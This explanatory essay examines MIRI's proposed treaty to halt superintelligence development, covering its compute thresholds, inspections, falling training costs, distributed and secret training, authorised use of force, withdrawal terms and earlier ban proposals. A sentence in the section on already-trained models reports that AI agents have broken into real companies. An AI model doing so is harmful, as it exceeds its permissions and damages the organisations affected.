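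There might be few enough AI researchers to monitor. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most researchers obey the law and investors would leave, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate also assumes that people do the research. AI systems already do some of it and may do most of it by the time a treaty takes effect, and copies of a program are much harder to find than scientists.

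Officials who suspect a particular site could request a challenge inspection, an idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host government would have 24 hours to grant access. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, whereas under the chemical treaty an inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The MIRI researchers expect both countries to run their own intelligence operations as well, which would help but could not replace inspectors counting the chips inside a building. The companion draft's majority vote is a much better rule, though perhaps neither country would accept it.

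### Better methods that need fewer chips

More efficient training would weaken these limits too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. The researchers propose restricting the research that causes the decline, setting the limits low from the start and lowering them if necessary. They admit that a sudden breakthrough could come with little warning. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone produced roughly two years' worth of progress.

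Recent figures make the problem look more urgent. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, used OpenAI's published results for 13 of its models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

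This does not mean that training efficiency improved seven times as fast, because more chips also lower the loss. The pseudonymous commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the jump came from catching up and will not recur. This explanation relies on public remarks and outside estimates, but it is plausible, and further data from other companies could test it.

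Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the data cut the computing needed 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for improvements in the models. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the balance could differ at the scale a treaty would regulate. The MIRI draft counts the selection and creation of data among the methods that need approval, but officials would have to decide when assembling a better dataset, such as a set of textbooks, becomes forbidden research.

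OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using loss to set limits. Each company would promise not to cross a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this would be a better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve, but he sees drawbacks in the proposal. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI also measured loss on its own private code, so companies would need a common test before anyone could compare their results. A treaty could use loss alongside compute to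 catch efficient models that a compute limit would miss.

### Scattered chips and secret projects

A developer could also spread its training over many small sites. Sixty-three buildings with 16 chips each would hold 1,008 chips, and no building would exceed the limit. If slow connections halved the chips' speed, together they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, and restricts research on this kind of training. That would make the training illegal, but inspectors would have to detect it, probably through sales records or an informer.

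A government has more ways to hide a project than a company does. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, which they see as a reason to act before governments build them. They expect a big project to need so many people that someone would reveal it. They accept that the agreement might fail and that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the halt.

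*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rivals could sustain a pause. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In the paper's example, cooperation can last through month 18.9. Verified safety research by both countries extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These periods depend on the example's assumptions, but all are far shorter than the decades MIRI wants. The draft would partly address the growth in computing power by letting the council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

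### Who may use force

One article would let any member take "Protective Actions" against a country, including a non-member, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Members would normally try trade sanctions and visa bans first. After that they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

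The researchers reply that states would use force against such a threat anyway, and that clear rules would deter violations and make abuse less likely. But the Executive Council would judge whether an attack was justified, and it decides by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto a finding against itself, while smaller countries would have no vote. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and lawyers disagree about how far that right lets a state strike first.

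Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The bombing is also a warning, because inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's most dangerous uranium since then. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy the records that would show whether the accusation behind it was true.

Leaving the agreement would be very difficult. A state would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and other members could still attack it afterwards if it resumed dangerous work. These conditions would prevent a withdrawal like North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they would also give governments a strong reason not to join.

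Critics also worry that governments would use the tracking of chips and researchers to control their own citizens. The researchers who proposed the halt accept that risk but argue that not halting would be worse, because between one and ten people at a company might then control the most powerful technology ever built.

### Lost benefits and a model already trained

Scher and colleagues concede that under the agreement people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, companies and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. They would protect existing services and specialised work such as drug discovery, and they argue that joining would let a country keep its chips. Still, many advances may depend on general models above the limit, and an exemption for narrower tools would not help patients who might have benefited from those advances.

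A halt on training also depends on existing models being safe to run. In August 2025 the researchers said that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. That claim is much harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into real companies and AI does part of the research at leading laboratories. To control how existing models are used, inspectors would have to examine what the models were being asked to do, which reveals far more about customers than counting operations does. The researchers acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive and might not work. Unless governments restricted the strongest existing models too, a halt today would preserve a more dangerous situation than the one MIRI planned for.

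### Earlier drafts and the campaigns for a ban

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would also set its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would forbid states to possess or use models above that level as well as to develop them. Few models exceeded the level in 2023, but today governments would have to shut down most leading AI services and find a way to recall model files that people have already downloaded. Under the draft, states would report their large concentrations of chips and practise stopping a dangerous training run. Inspections and an enforcement agency are left to later negotiations. The MIRI draft tries to avoid this by including the institutions in the agreement itself.

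Public campaigns have mostly asked for something simpler. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments in September to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

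Campaigners can win support for a ban on superintelligence without settling how many chips a person may own. But a ban that names only superintelligence gives inspectors nothing to measure until somebody has built it. The MIRI draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so inspectors would have to prove only how much computing a developer used, not what the developer intended.

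The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they expect that leaders who understood the danger would find it. That may be true of leaders who believe the risk of extinction is 10 percent. Many governments do not believe this, and one that puts the risk much lower would see mainly the drawbacks of the agreement. The early stages require less of such a government. It could count its chips, exchange lists of data centres and pay for research on monitoring without first agreeing that superintelligence would kill everyone.
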